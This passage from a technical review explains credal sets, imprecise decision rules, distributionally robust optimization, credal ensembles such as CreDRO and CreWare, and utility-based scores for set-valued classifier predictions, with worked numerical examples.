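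Ranking the classes by lower probability and summing those values doesn't reliably find the smallest region. The lower probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 sum to 0.73 because the minimums occur under different distributions, but the three classes together have a probability of at least 0.90 under every distribution in the set. A program can check every subset when there are few classes, but it has to solve an integer optimisation problem when there are many. If the search stops early, the region may be larger than necessary but still has the required lower probability.

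If the true distribution belongs to the credal set, the region contains the right answer for that particular instance with probability at least 1 − γ. If it lies outside the set but within a total variation distance δ of some member, the probability is at least 1 − γ − δ, so a distance of 0.05 reduces a 90 per cent guarantee to 85 per cent. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Caprio and colleagues prove a matching result for networks whose outputs shift, for example because an image is corrupted. Without a limit on the distance there is no guarantee, since the true distribution could give class 5 a probability of 1.

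This matters because, in the tests described earlier, the credal wrapper's sets did not contain the annotators' distribution more often than not. In those cases, the region may still cover the right answer often enough, but this is not guaranteed.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes cases by how far a user can trust the credal sets. If every set contains the true distribution, the prediction regions reach the chosen coverage level, 1 − γ, for every instance. If at least a fraction 1 − ε of the sets contain the true distribution, the regions reach that level for at least the same fraction of instances. Overall coverage could therefore be as low as 81 per cent when ε and γ are both 0.1. If the fraction of sets containing the true distribution is unknown, the method needs a separate calibration step.

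*CREDO* (2026) adds a calibration step when the outcome is a number. It builds an interval that allows for both randomness and disagreement within the credal set, then measures how far the true values fall outside it on held-out cases and widens the interval accordingly. Average coverage then depends on new cases being exchangeable with the held-out ones, not on the credal set containing the true distribution.

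Conformal prediction and credal regions are more closely related than this two-step method suggests. A standard conformal method scores each candidate answer by the share of cases, counting the candidate itself, that look at least as unusual as the candidate. It returns every answer whose score exceeds γ. In *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove that if at least one answer has a score of 1, the returned answers are also the imprecise highest density region of a particular credal set. That credal set contains every distribution that gives each group of answers a probability no higher than the highest score in the group.

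Suppose the scores are 1 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", and γ is 0.1. The conformal method returns "cat" and "dog". In the credal set, "fox" has a probability of at most 0.05, so "cat or dog" has a lower probability of 0.95. The lower probability of "cat" alone is only 0.70, so the smallest region is again "cat" and "dog". The coverage guarantee still comes from exchangeability and still holds only on average.

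### What the rules cost to compute

When linear constraints define the credal set, finding the smallest or largest expected loss of one answer is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. For k answers, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance*, count k linear programs for Γ-maximin or Γ-maximax and 2k − 1 for interval dominance. Interval dominance first finds the answer with the best worst case, then compares that worst case with the best case of each other answer.

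Maximality compares pairs of answers, which may take k(k − 1) programs for k classes. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, halve this number by picking any one distribution in the set and ranking the answers by their expected result under it. An answer can't lose under every distribution to one that ranks below it, so it only has to be compared with the answers above it. For ten classes, the worst case falls from 90 programs to 45, compared with 19 for interval dominance and 10 for a gamma rule. Troffaes had suggested running interval dominance first to remove weak candidates with little computation, but in the 2019 benchmarks the sorted method was fastest without this step in every scenario.

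Carranza Alarcón and Destercke describe E-admissibility as typically harder to compute than maximality, although it needs fewer programs. It needs one per answer, but each is larger because it compares the answer with all its rivals at once. The way the set is specified may also explain part of the difficulty. If a short list of distributions generates the set, maximality only requires checking those, because a rival that wins under all of them also wins under every mixture. E-admissibility also requires searching the mixtures, since an answer may be best only under a mixture, as 01 is in the four-distribution example.

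Applying either rule by brute force is impractical when the answers are label vectors. With twenty labels, there are 550 billion pairs of vectors to compare, although Hamming loss allows a much faster method. Other rules suit long sequences of decisions. Troffaes points out that interval dominance doesn't work with dynamic programming, which is the usual way to solve such problems, working backwards from the last step.

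### One action or several

An email filter has to deliver a message or hold it back, so it can't act on a list containing both options. Gamma-maximin is a reasonable choice when the designer wants to minimize the worst expected loss across the set. But its answer can depend on a single extreme distribution. In the four-distribution example it picks 11, and without the fourth distribution it would pick 00. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin show that shifting each distribution by up to δ in total variation can't change the answer if its lower probability exceeds every rival's by more than 2δ. Here the margin is 0.1, so 11 is safe against shifts smaller than 0.05.

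Some systems need a single probability distribution instead of a single class. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, obtain one with a form of gamma-maximin, which they combine with conditional value-at-risk to limit the worst losses. Log-loss penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. Under this loss, and without conditional value-at-risk, the rule picks the distribution in the set with the highest entropy, which is the one closest to uniform. It gives 0.5 for a label with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, and 0.6 for one between 0.6 and 0.9. This protects against overconfidence, but anyone who receives only the 0.5 can't tell whether the probability is known to be 0.5 or only known to lie between 0.2 and 0.7.

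A list is more useful when someone can act on it. A doctor who receives two possible diagnoses can order the test that best separates them, or choose a treatment that suits both. When there are several labels to predict, a list of complete vectors also preserves combinations that a partial vector would lose. A system can also mark one answer as the default. The gamma-maximin answer is convenient because it is always in the list from maximality, though not necessarily in the shorter list from E-admissibility.

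The system can also report why it abstains. In the method by Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, the classifier abstains when the highest entropy in the credal set is close to the maximum possible. It treats the lowest entropy in the set as aleatoric uncertainty and the gap between the lowest and highest as epistemic, then reports which is larger if its bounds are tight enough to determine this. These labels can mislead. If the probability of class 1 is between 0.2 and 0.7, the lowest entropy is 0.72 bits and the highest is 1 bit, so the classifier attributes most of the uncertainty to randomness. A user might then decide not to collect more data, although more data could show that the probability is close to 0.2 and that class 0 is the right prediction.

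## Classifiers trained against the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) applies the principle behind gamma-maximin to the choice of classifier. Ordinary training minimizes average loss on the training cases, which is sensible if future cases will come from the same distribution. DRO instead minimizes the highest expected loss that any distribution in its ambiguity set would produce.

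### Four losses

Suppose a model has losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 on four training cases. Ordinary training gives every case a weight of 1, so the average loss is 0.9. If future cases may resemble some of these four more than others, a designer can let the weights vary. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level δ is the largest weighted average when no weight exceeds 1/δ:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\delta} = \max_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i \qquad \text{with } 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\delta} \text{ and } \sum_{i} w_i = N$$

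To protect the worst half of the cases, the designer sets δ = 0.5, so no weight can exceed 2. The largest result comes from giving the largest loss as much weight as the limit allows, then the next largest, until the weights add up to 4. The weights are then 2, 2, 0 and 0:

$$\frac{2 \times 2.0 + 2 \times 1.0 + 0 \times 0.4 + 0 \times 0.2}{4} = 1.5$$

This is the average of the two largest losses. With δ = 1 the result is the average of all the losses, 0.9, and with δ = 0.25 it is the largest loss, 2.0.

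A second model might have losses of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Its average loss is 1.05, so the first model does better under ordinary training. But the second model's average over its worst half is only 1.15, so it does better under DRO with δ = 0.5. The worst cases change as the model improves during training, so the algorithm has to keep finding them.

### Divergence, transport and groups

The oldest ambiguity sets fix a few moments, such as the mean and variance, and include every distribution that matches them. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets contain distributions that ample data would rule out. Most newer sets contain the distributions within some distance of the training data.

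One way to measure that distance is an f-divergence, which depends on the ratio between the new and old probability of each case:

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. These sets can only reweight cases that appear in the training data, because a case with probability zero there must keep probability zero.

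For a chi-squared set of radius ρ, the worst expected loss is the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. According to *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026), this formula holds provided no weight would have to be negative. The four losses have a standard deviation of 0.7, so a radius of 0.25 gives 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.25. The weights are about 1.79, 1.07, 0.64 and 0.50, which are less extreme than the CVaR weights.

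A set of distributions defined by a transport distance can include cases that are absent from the training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement needed to turn one into the other, where each move counts as the probability moved times the distance it travels. Each of the four cases has a probability of 1/4, so shifting one of them by 0.4 uses up 0.1 of the allowed radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (2024) lists as an advantage that such a set contains continuous distributions even though the training data are discrete. The distance can also treat features and labels differently. In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026), a separate constant κ penalises label changes, and a designer who trusts the labels would choose a large κ. If changing a label counts as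 a distance of 2, doing so for one of the four cases uses up 0.5 of the radius.

In logistic regression with fixed labels, moving a data point by a distance d can raise its loss by at most d times the length of the model's weight vector β, so the worst-case loss within a transport radius of ε is the average loss plus a penalty of ε‖β‖. Statisticians already used such penalties against overfitting, and Kuhn and colleagues describe robustness as one explanation of why the penalties work. When ε = 0, the penalty vanishes and the method in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) becomes ordinary logistic regression.

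Group DRO minimizes the average loss of the worst-performing group, where the designer specifies the groups, such as patients from different hospitals. If the first and third cases form one group and the second and fourth form another, the group averages are 1.2 and 0.6, so the worst-case loss is 1.2. This is less than the 1.5 from CVaR because the weights of both cases in a group have to rise together. The usual algorithm multiplies a group's weight by an exponential function of its loss at each training step, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

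### One model, no abstention

DRO produces a single precise classifier, which does not use the ambiguity set after training. Uncertainty about the distribution can still affect its forecasts through training. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. Ordinary training with log-loss gives heads a probability of 0.6. With CVaR at δ = 0.9, reweighting the tosses can move the share of heads from 0.56 to 0.67, and the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss is 0.56, the value in that range closest to one half. With δ = 0.5, the share can range from 0.2 to 1, and the best forecast is 0.5.

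These ranges would be the same after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, because δ alone determines how far the weights can move. They describe how much the future might differ from the past, not how little the learner knows. The user sees only the number 0.56 or 0.5, not the range.

Löhr and colleagues call DRO sets and credal sets orthogonal. The usual DRO set contains different weightings of the training losses, while a credal set contains the distributions that plausible models predict for one instance. For example, weighting the losses of four past patients by 2, 2, 0 and 0 does not by itself give a probability interval for the next patient.

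Some methods, however, use a set of distributions over each instance's label. *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification* (2021) takes the worst case over possible label distributions separately for each training instance. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) puts a transport ball around the estimated distribution of the true label, given the instance and the labels several annotators assigned to it. Both sets resemble credal labels, but both papers still use the worst case to train a precise classifier.

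Too much protection can also make that classifier useless. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) reports a logistic regression trained with a transport set on only 20 labelled breast cancer cases. The model's predictions lost all confidence at a radius much smaller than the distance to the true distribution, so any radius large enough to guarantee protection would have made the model useless. This can happen because of the penalty ε‖β‖. Once ε is large enough, the best weights are all zero, and every patient gets the same probability. A credal classifier, by contrast, can abstain on one unusual patient and still give a firm answer for the next.

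### When the worst case changes nothing

In the coin example, DRO moved the forecast from 0.6 towards one half but never past it, so someone who only has to call heads or tails has no reason to switch. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved general results of this kind for ambiguity sets defined by an f-divergence in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*

Their first theorem concerns zero-one loss, where each case has a loss of 0 or 1. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the share of cases the model gets wrong. With CVaR at δ = 0.5, for example, an error rate of 20 per cent becomes a worst-case error of 40 per cent, and 30 per cent becomes 60. The model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst-case errors are 100 per cent.

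In practice, classifiers are trained on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, because zero-one loss is hard to minimise. The second theorem covers common smoother losses under strong assumptions: f is differentiable, the model can represent any function, and the learner has access to the true training distribution. DRO then has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution, though its probabilities may differ, as they did for the coin.

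The third theorem drops the assumptions of unlimited data and an unlimited model, but applies only to models with a single real-valued output. Any point where DRO training can converge is also a point where ordinary training can converge with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to badly wrong predictions. The resulting classifier may differ from the one the original loss would give. But training with a steeper loss still fits the model to the training distribution, and it makes the model more sensitive to outliers. The conclusion is less discouraging for regression, because users often train and test with the same loss, and in that case they want robustness in that loss.

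Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting every case have its own weight, because the worst distribution then concentrates on whatever the model gets wrong. They propose letting only the proportions of user-defined groups change. Suppose nine tenths of cases belong to group A and one tenth to group B. One model errs on 5 per cent of A and 45 per cent of B, or 9 per cent overall, and another errs on 12 per cent of each. The first model has the lower worst-case error if each case can be reweighted freely. If only the group proportions can change, the first model's error could reach 45 per cent while the second's would stay at 12, so the second has the lower worst-case error when the set of allowed proportions is large enough.

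They compared the methods on eight data sets with linear models. The table gives each method's error rate on four of them, first on ordinary test data and then under the worst shift in class proportions:

| Data set | Ordinary training | DRO, free weights | DRO, grouped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
| Blood | 22.4%, 62.3% | 26.7%, 53.5% | 33.4%, 36.7% |
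| Letter | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2%, 39.5% | 30.8%, 47.9% | 32.2%, 39.6% |

In twelve comparisons, including four further tests with shifts between subcategories, free weights beat ordinary training under the shift in only two, Blood and Letter. Grouped weights beat it in eleven, usually with more errors on ordinary test data. But the tests used the same groups and radius as the training, so they show what grouped DRO can do when the designer has correctly guessed how the data will shift.

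### Large models and badly chosen groups

Large networks pose a different problem because they can fit every training case perfectly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM is empirical risk minimisation, the technical name for ordinary training.

A linear model with three weights and two training cases illustrates the argument. The first case has features (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the second has features (0, 1, 0) and target −1. All the weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the two feature vectors to the weights, so the third weight stays at zero. The only weights that then fit both cases are (1, −1, 0). Giving the second case ten times the importance changes the speed of training, but training still ends at these weights.

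Zhai and colleagues prove this for linear models with more parameters than cases, provided the cases are linearly independent and the training error goes to zero. They also ran ordinary training, fixed reweighting and group DRO on six images of handwritten digits, and all three ended with the same model weights. For very wide neural networks, they prove that the predictions become nearly identical. That proof assumes each case's importance settles at a positive value, which may not hold in CVaR training because it gives many cases zero importance. With regularisation, the model still ends up close to the ordinary one unless the regularisation is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result with the same assumption about the number of parameters.

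Theory also suggests that DRO can do much better than ordinary training if the class of models is large but the best model's loss is simple. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) derives an error bound for DRO that depends on the complexity of the best model's loss instead of the size of the whole class.

Recent experiments support the view of Hu and colleagues that structure matters. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested classifiers on the Adult data with a shift in education levels. Accuracy on the worst group was 8 per cent with ordinary training, 3 per cent with unstructured DRO and 56 per cent with group DRO. A new method that also allows for uncertainty within each group reached 61 per cent. These gains do not contradict the theorems of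 Zhai and colleagues, which concern models that fit their training data perfectly.

Group DRO can raise or lower accuracy on the worst group depending on how the groups are chosen, as *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found. Even well-chosen groups give little protection when the data within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of photos, and most existing methods became notably less accurate on their worst group. A similar change to a set of celebrity portraits cut one leading method's worst-group accuracy by about 35 per cent.

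Designers may not always have to supply the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) describes a method that adapts pretrained models for tabular data using groups it estimates. The method's worst-group accuracy averaged 72.6 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 71.8 per cent for group DRO with the true groups. With the true groups, the method reached 73.7 per cent.

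### Several labels

There is little published work on worst-case training for multi-label classifiers. *Adversarial Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2018) is the closest, and addresses problems where most labels have very few training cases. The features that mark a rare label in the training data may be missing from the test data, so the method trains against small, harmful changes to the features. This is robust optimization over inputs rather than over a set of distributions. The method handles each label separately, as Hamming loss permits, and the resulting problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty.

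In DRO, if an exact match is required, each label vector acts as a single class and the loss is 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues' first theorem then applies, so free reweighting can't change which of two models is better. Hamming loss takes more values, so reweighting can matter. Suppose two models each make two label errors on four cases, the first on different cases and the second on the same case. Both have an average Hamming loss of 0.5, but over the worst quarter of cases, the first has a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 2.

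The average Hamming loss splits into separate problems for each label, but the worst case doesn't. Suppose one of the first model's errors is on label 1 and the other is on label 2. Taking the worst quarter for each label separately gives a loss of 1 per label, or 2 in total. The true worst case is 1, because no case has both errors. Training each label against its own worst distribution therefore guards against a combination that the ambiguity set excludes. How much this worsens predictions in practice is an open question.

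### An ensemble with different levels of protection

A designer who doesn't know how far future data will shift has no obvious way to choose δ. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) use a range of levels instead, in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their method, CreDRO, trains M networks and gives network i the level

$$\delta_i = \delta_G + (1 - \delta_G)\,\frac{i-1}{M-1}$$

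where δ_G is the strictest level. With five networks and δ_G = 0.5, the levels are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. The first network learns only from the 64 photos with the highest loss in each batch of 128, the second from the worst 80, and so on up to the last, which uses all 128 and so trains in the ordinary way. For a new photo, the lowest and highest probabilities of each class form a box.

Kaizheng Wang and other colleagues had already combined DRO and credal sets in 2024, in a method called credal deep ensembles. Each network in the ensemble has two outputs per class, a lower and an upper probability. The DRO loss trains the lower one and the ordinary loss trains the upper one. All the networks share a single δ, so they differ mainly because of their random starting weights. CreDRO uses standard networks, which disagree partly because they are trained with different values of δ.

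For the coin with six heads in ten tosses, levels from 0.5 to 1 would give probabilities of heads from 0.5 to 0.6. Like the ranges from a single δ, this interval reflects an assumed shift and not a shortage of data. It also extends only towards one half, so no member gives tails a probability above one half. If Hu and colleagues' second theorem carries over to CVaR, then with any sufficiently flexible model and enough data, the members would similarly predict the same class, though their confidence may differ. A skeptical classifier would then abstain mostly because of random starts and limited data, as with an ordinary ensemble.

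Wang and colleagues tested CreDRO mainly on detecting unfamiliar images, which is an indirect and disputed test of uncertainty. Using twenty networks trained on CIFAR-10 photos, CreDRO gave a random house-number image a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 photo 97.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 95.7 per cent for DRO without a credal set, 94.8 for a plain ensemble and 94.3 for credal deep ensembles. The credal wrapper, which puts a box around an ordinary ensemble's predictions, also reached 95.7 per cent. CreDRO had the highest scores on four other sets of unfamiliar images too. Training five networks with CreDRO took about 5 per cent longer than training an ordinary ensemble.

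Two details suggest that the different levels of δ explain only part of this lead. CreDRO's last network trains on every photo, just like a member of a plain ensemble, yet it classified 95.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photos correctly, against about 94.3 per cent for the plain members. DRO can't account for that gap, so some other part of the training may have differed. The results also barely depended on δ_G. With five networks and δ_G = 0.9, even the strictest member learns from 115 of every 128 photos, but CreDRO still scored 96.1 per cent on house numbers, against 93.8 for the wrapper. Wang and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the method is robust to the choice of δ_G, but it could equally mean that the gain comes from something other than the different levels of δ.

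The experiments with wrong labels are more convincing. A method that concentrates on high losses might be expected to learn from the mislabelled photos above all. Wang and colleagues gave 10 or 20 per cent of the training photos random labels and added a control that put extra weight on randomly chosen photos:

| House-number detection, five networks | 10% wrong labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
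| CreDRO | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| Random extra weight | 88.7% | 83.8% |
| Credal wrapper | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| Credal deep ensembles | 86.4% | 81.0% |

Here CreDRO's ordinarily trained member was about as accurate as the wrapper's members, so a difference in training is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that mislabelled photos produce erratic losses, while photos from under-represented groups stay hard throughout training and so are selected more consistently. But with 20 per cent wrong labels, credal deep ensembles detected pictures of clothing better than CreDRO did, scoring 93.3 per cent against 89.8.

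A medical test used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images in which the classifier must recognise tumour tissue. The training images came from three medical centres that used one make of scanner, and the 256,000 test images came from two centres that used other makes. When each method rejected its most uncertain cases first, CreDRO had the best average accuracy over all rejection rates, ahead of a plain ensemble and credal deep ensembles. Credal deep ensembles became less accurate as they rejected more cases, which means they were right more often on the cases they rejected than on those they kept. The comparison didn't include the credal wrapper, so it doesn't show how much of CreDRO's advantage came from the box alone.

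### A set that depends on nearby evidence

CreWare, which Löhr and colleagues introduced in October 2026, widens the set when few training cases resemble the new one. It needs only one trained network. The network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images tend to have similar embeddings. Every nearby training case gets a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with its distance from the new case. The sum of these weights is the total evidence e(x), and each class's share of it gives a local estimate p̂. The credal set contains every distribution p close enough to that estimate:

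$$\left\{\,p : \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}\,\right\}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula comes from applying a relative-likelihood threshold α to the nearby cases alone, with the evidence in place of a count. With a local estimate of 0.6, an α of 0.8 and evidence of 10, the interval is the same as for the coin with six heads in ten tosses, from 0.49 to 0.70. If the evidence is 1, it runs from 0.28 to 0.87. Two photos with the same predicted probabilities can therefore have very different sets, which isn't possible with decalibration. But the method depends on the embedding, and a strange image that the network places close to familiar ones will get a narrow set.

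Löhr and colleagues compared CreWare with other credal methods, including their own reimplementation of CreDRO. These are their scores for detecting images from outside CIFAR-10, beside the earlier results of Wang and colleagues with the same number of networks:

| Detection score, ten networks for the ensembles | Credal wrapper | CreDRO | CreWare |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, Wang and colleagues | 0.946 | 0.970 | – |
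| House numbers, Löhr and colleagues | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 0.911 | 0.921 | – |
| CIFAR-100, Löhr and colleagues | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.931 |

In the second study, CreDRO's lead over the wrapper was almost gone on house numbers and gone on CIFAR-100 photos. On house numbers, CreDRO scored about the same in both studies, while the wrapper did much better in the second. This fits the suspicion that the first study used weaker training for the wrapper's networks. However, the second study did not repeat the first exactly. Löhr and colleagues held out a tenth of the training photos, kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on those photos, and used the same training settings for all the ensembles.

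In another test, the networks were trained to classify blood cells and then tested on six other kinds of medical image. CreDRO scored below the wrapper on all six. On breast images both scored under 0.03, so they were almost always more uncertain about the familiar blood cells than about the unfamiliar images. CreWare scored 0.98, but it has an advantage in such tests because it directly compares each new image with the training data.

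Löhr and colleagues then turn each set into a single forecast by applying gamma-maximin to the largest losses. CVaR has a second formula that makes this possible:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau}(L) = \min_{v}\left\{v + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(L - v,\, 0)\right]\right\}$$

For the four losses from the start of this section, τ = 0.5 and v = 1 give 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, as before. Only losses above the threshold v count, and only by the amount of the excess. The decision rule picks the forecast p with the smallest worst-case excess over the credal set 𝒬ₓ:

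$$\tilde p = \arg\min_{p}\ \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_x}\ \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\left[\max(\ell(p, Y) - v,\, 0)\right]$$

The threshold v comes from held-out data. This rule changes the forecast even without epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is log-loss and v is 0.5. Lowering the first probability to 0.61 raises its loss only to 0.5, which the rule does not penalize. The second probability rises to 0.39, which cuts the loss on the rarer outcome from 1.61 to 0.93. The level τ controls caution about unlucky outcomes, while α controls caution about a wrong estimate.

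Löhr and colleagues tested the method under distribution shift by corrupting the blood-cell images with increasing severity. CreWare's sets grew substantially as accuracy fell, while those of the other credal methods barely grew. On corrupted tissue images, CreWare with the decision rule matched or beat two methods that train directly on CVaR, as measured by the average of the worst losses. Its overall average loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones. Any forecaster can get part of this improvement by giving less extreme probabilities. As α approaches zero, the forecasts become uniform, which limits the worst losses but makes the average loss much higher.

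They also simulated a hospital that can send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries a loss of 20. The average loss over the worst decisions was 10.2 for an ordinary network and 6.7 for CreWare. CreWare also did better than admitting everyone to intensive care, which would give a loss of 8 by the same measure. The simulation suits the method, because the training data include only about six of 120 septic patients with an unusual presentation.

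The driving experiment shows how the two kinds of caution differ. A car can reach its goal in 8 steps by crossing three hazardous cells, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, or take a safe detour of 26 steps. The short route ends in a crash 27 per cent of the time, but its expected reward is 20.4, against 14 for the detour. An agent that maximises expected reward under its estimates usually takes the short route. A second agent uses the same estimates but guards against the worst tenth of outcomes. It avoids the short route once it knows the risk, but if its data contain no crashes, it estimates the risk as zero and takes the short route.

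The third agent adds a credal set for each cell. With α = 0.15, a cell's crash probability could still be as high as 0.85 after one crash-free observation, and the upper limit falls to 0.21 after eight. This agent never crashed, however few observations it had. If the cells were harmless, the same caution would reduce its reward. After twenty crash-free observations of each cell, the upper limit would still be 0.09 per cell, or about 25 per cent for the route, and the agent would take the detour for a reward of 14 instead of the short road for 32.

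## Scoring predictions that are allowed to be incomplete

If accuracy means the share of answers that contain the true class, a classifier that returns every class for every case scores 100 per cent but gives its user no information. A useful score has to give less credit to longer answers, and someone has to decide how much less.

### Credit for a correct answer with several classes

Discounted accuracy scores a prediction of k classes as 1/k if it includes the true class and 0 otherwise. Researchers used this score without a justification until *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derived it from a betting game.

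In the game, a classifier names one class and scores 1 if that class is the true one. A credal classifier that has narrowed the options to k classes can play by picking one of them at random with equal probability, which makes it right 1/k of the time, whichever of them is true. Any other way of picking gives at least one of the k classes a chance below 1/k, and that class might be the true one. So 1/k is the highest average score the classifier can guarantee.

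Under this derivation, a cautious answer has the same expected score as a random pick from the classes it includes. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (Corani and Mignatti, 2014) describes two doctors who have to say whether patients are healthy or diseased. "Doctor random" guesses, while "doctor vacuous" always names both possibilities. Both average 0.5, although only doctor vacuous admits to not knowing. The same problem affects real comparisons, because a precise classifier whose answer always lies inside the credal classifier's set gets the higher score if it chooses within the set better than chance.

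Doctor vacuous does differ from doctor random in one respect, because the score for each visit never varies. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore apply a utility function to the discounted accuracy x. A concave function, which rises more and more slowly, expresses aversion to risk. Two quadratic functions have become common:

$$u_{65}(x) = 1.6x - 0.6x^2, \qquad u_{80}(x) = 2.2x - 1.2x^2$$

Their names refer to the credit for a correct answer with two classes:

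| Answer | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two classes, including the true one | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Three classes, including the true one | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Ten classes, including the true one | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| True class missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discounted accuracy is risk-neutral, so it values a guaranteed half point as much as a 50 per cent chance of a whole point. Under u65, the guaranteed half point is worth as much as a 65 per cent chance of a whole point, and under u80 as much as an 80 per cent chance. In a problem with two classes, a person who knows the probabilities should therefore name both classes whenever the likelier one has a probability below 0.65 under u65, or below 0.80 under u80. This is the same as setting the loss for abstaining at 0.35 or 0.20, respectively.

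These scores only partly solve the original problem. With two classes, a classifier that always returns both gets 0.80 under u80, so it beats a precise classifier that is 79 per cent accurate.

The argument from risk also depends on how many predictions are judged together. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the day's total. For one or two diagnoses with two classes, a logarithmic utility gives doctor vacuous an advantage of about 0.06. If the utility applies to the total from 200 diagnoses, the advantage is about 0.002, because good and bad guesses nearly cancel out. Averaging u65 or u80 over test cases takes the patient's point of view, so a hospital manager who cares only about yearly totals has little reason to use either.

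### The score can decide the winner

With two classes, a credal classifier and a precise one often give the same answer whenever the credal classifier is decisive. Their scores then differ only on the cases where the credal classifier returns both classes. It gets 0.65 or 0.80 for each of those cases, so it scores higher overall if the precise classifier's accuracy on them is below that value.

Zaffalon and colleagues compared naive Bayes with the naive credal classifier on artificial data, giving a credit of 0.65 for returning both classes. With 25 training cases, the credal classifier returned both classes for 20 per cent of test cases, and naive Bayes was right on 64 per cent of these. With 100 training cases, the credal classifier returned both for 4 per cent, and naive Bayes was right on 54 per cent of these. The credal classifier scored higher both times, but only by about 0.002 to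 0.004, as calculated from these percentages. Zaffalon and colleagues consider any credit between 0.6 and 0.8 reasonable, and at 0.6 naive Bayes would have scored higher with 25 training cases.

Corani and Mignatti found a similar dependence when they predicted where marmots dig burrows in an Alpine valley. They averaged over models with different combinations of six features, such as slope and altitude, using a set of priors over the models. One version gave every feature the same prior probability of being relevant and let that probability vary. A wider version let each feature's probability vary separately, and so abstained more often. Ordinary Bayesian averaging was right on about 60 per cent of the cases where the narrower version abstained, and on about 70 per cent of those where the wider one did. The second figure lies between the scores that u65 and u80 give for abstaining, 0.65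 and 0.80. The narrower version scored higher under u65, while the wider one scored higher under u80 once there were more than about 60 training cases.

Other formulas for the credit have the same weakness. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) covers a family of scores that depend only on the answer's length and whether it contains the true class. One is the F1 score from information retrieval, which gives a correct answer of k classes a credit of 2/(1 + k), or 0.67 for two classes. Another is recall, which gives full credit to a correct answer of any length, so a classifier that always returns every class gets a perfect score.

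*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) instead proposes inferring the credit from a user's choices between classifiers. Suppose one classifier always names a single class and is right 80 per cent of the time. Another names a single class in 70 per cent of cases, is right in 90 per cent of those, and returns both classes for the rest. If c is the credit for returning both, the first scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.63 + 0.3c. For a user who prefers the second, c must therefore be more than about 0.57, and further choices would narrow the range.

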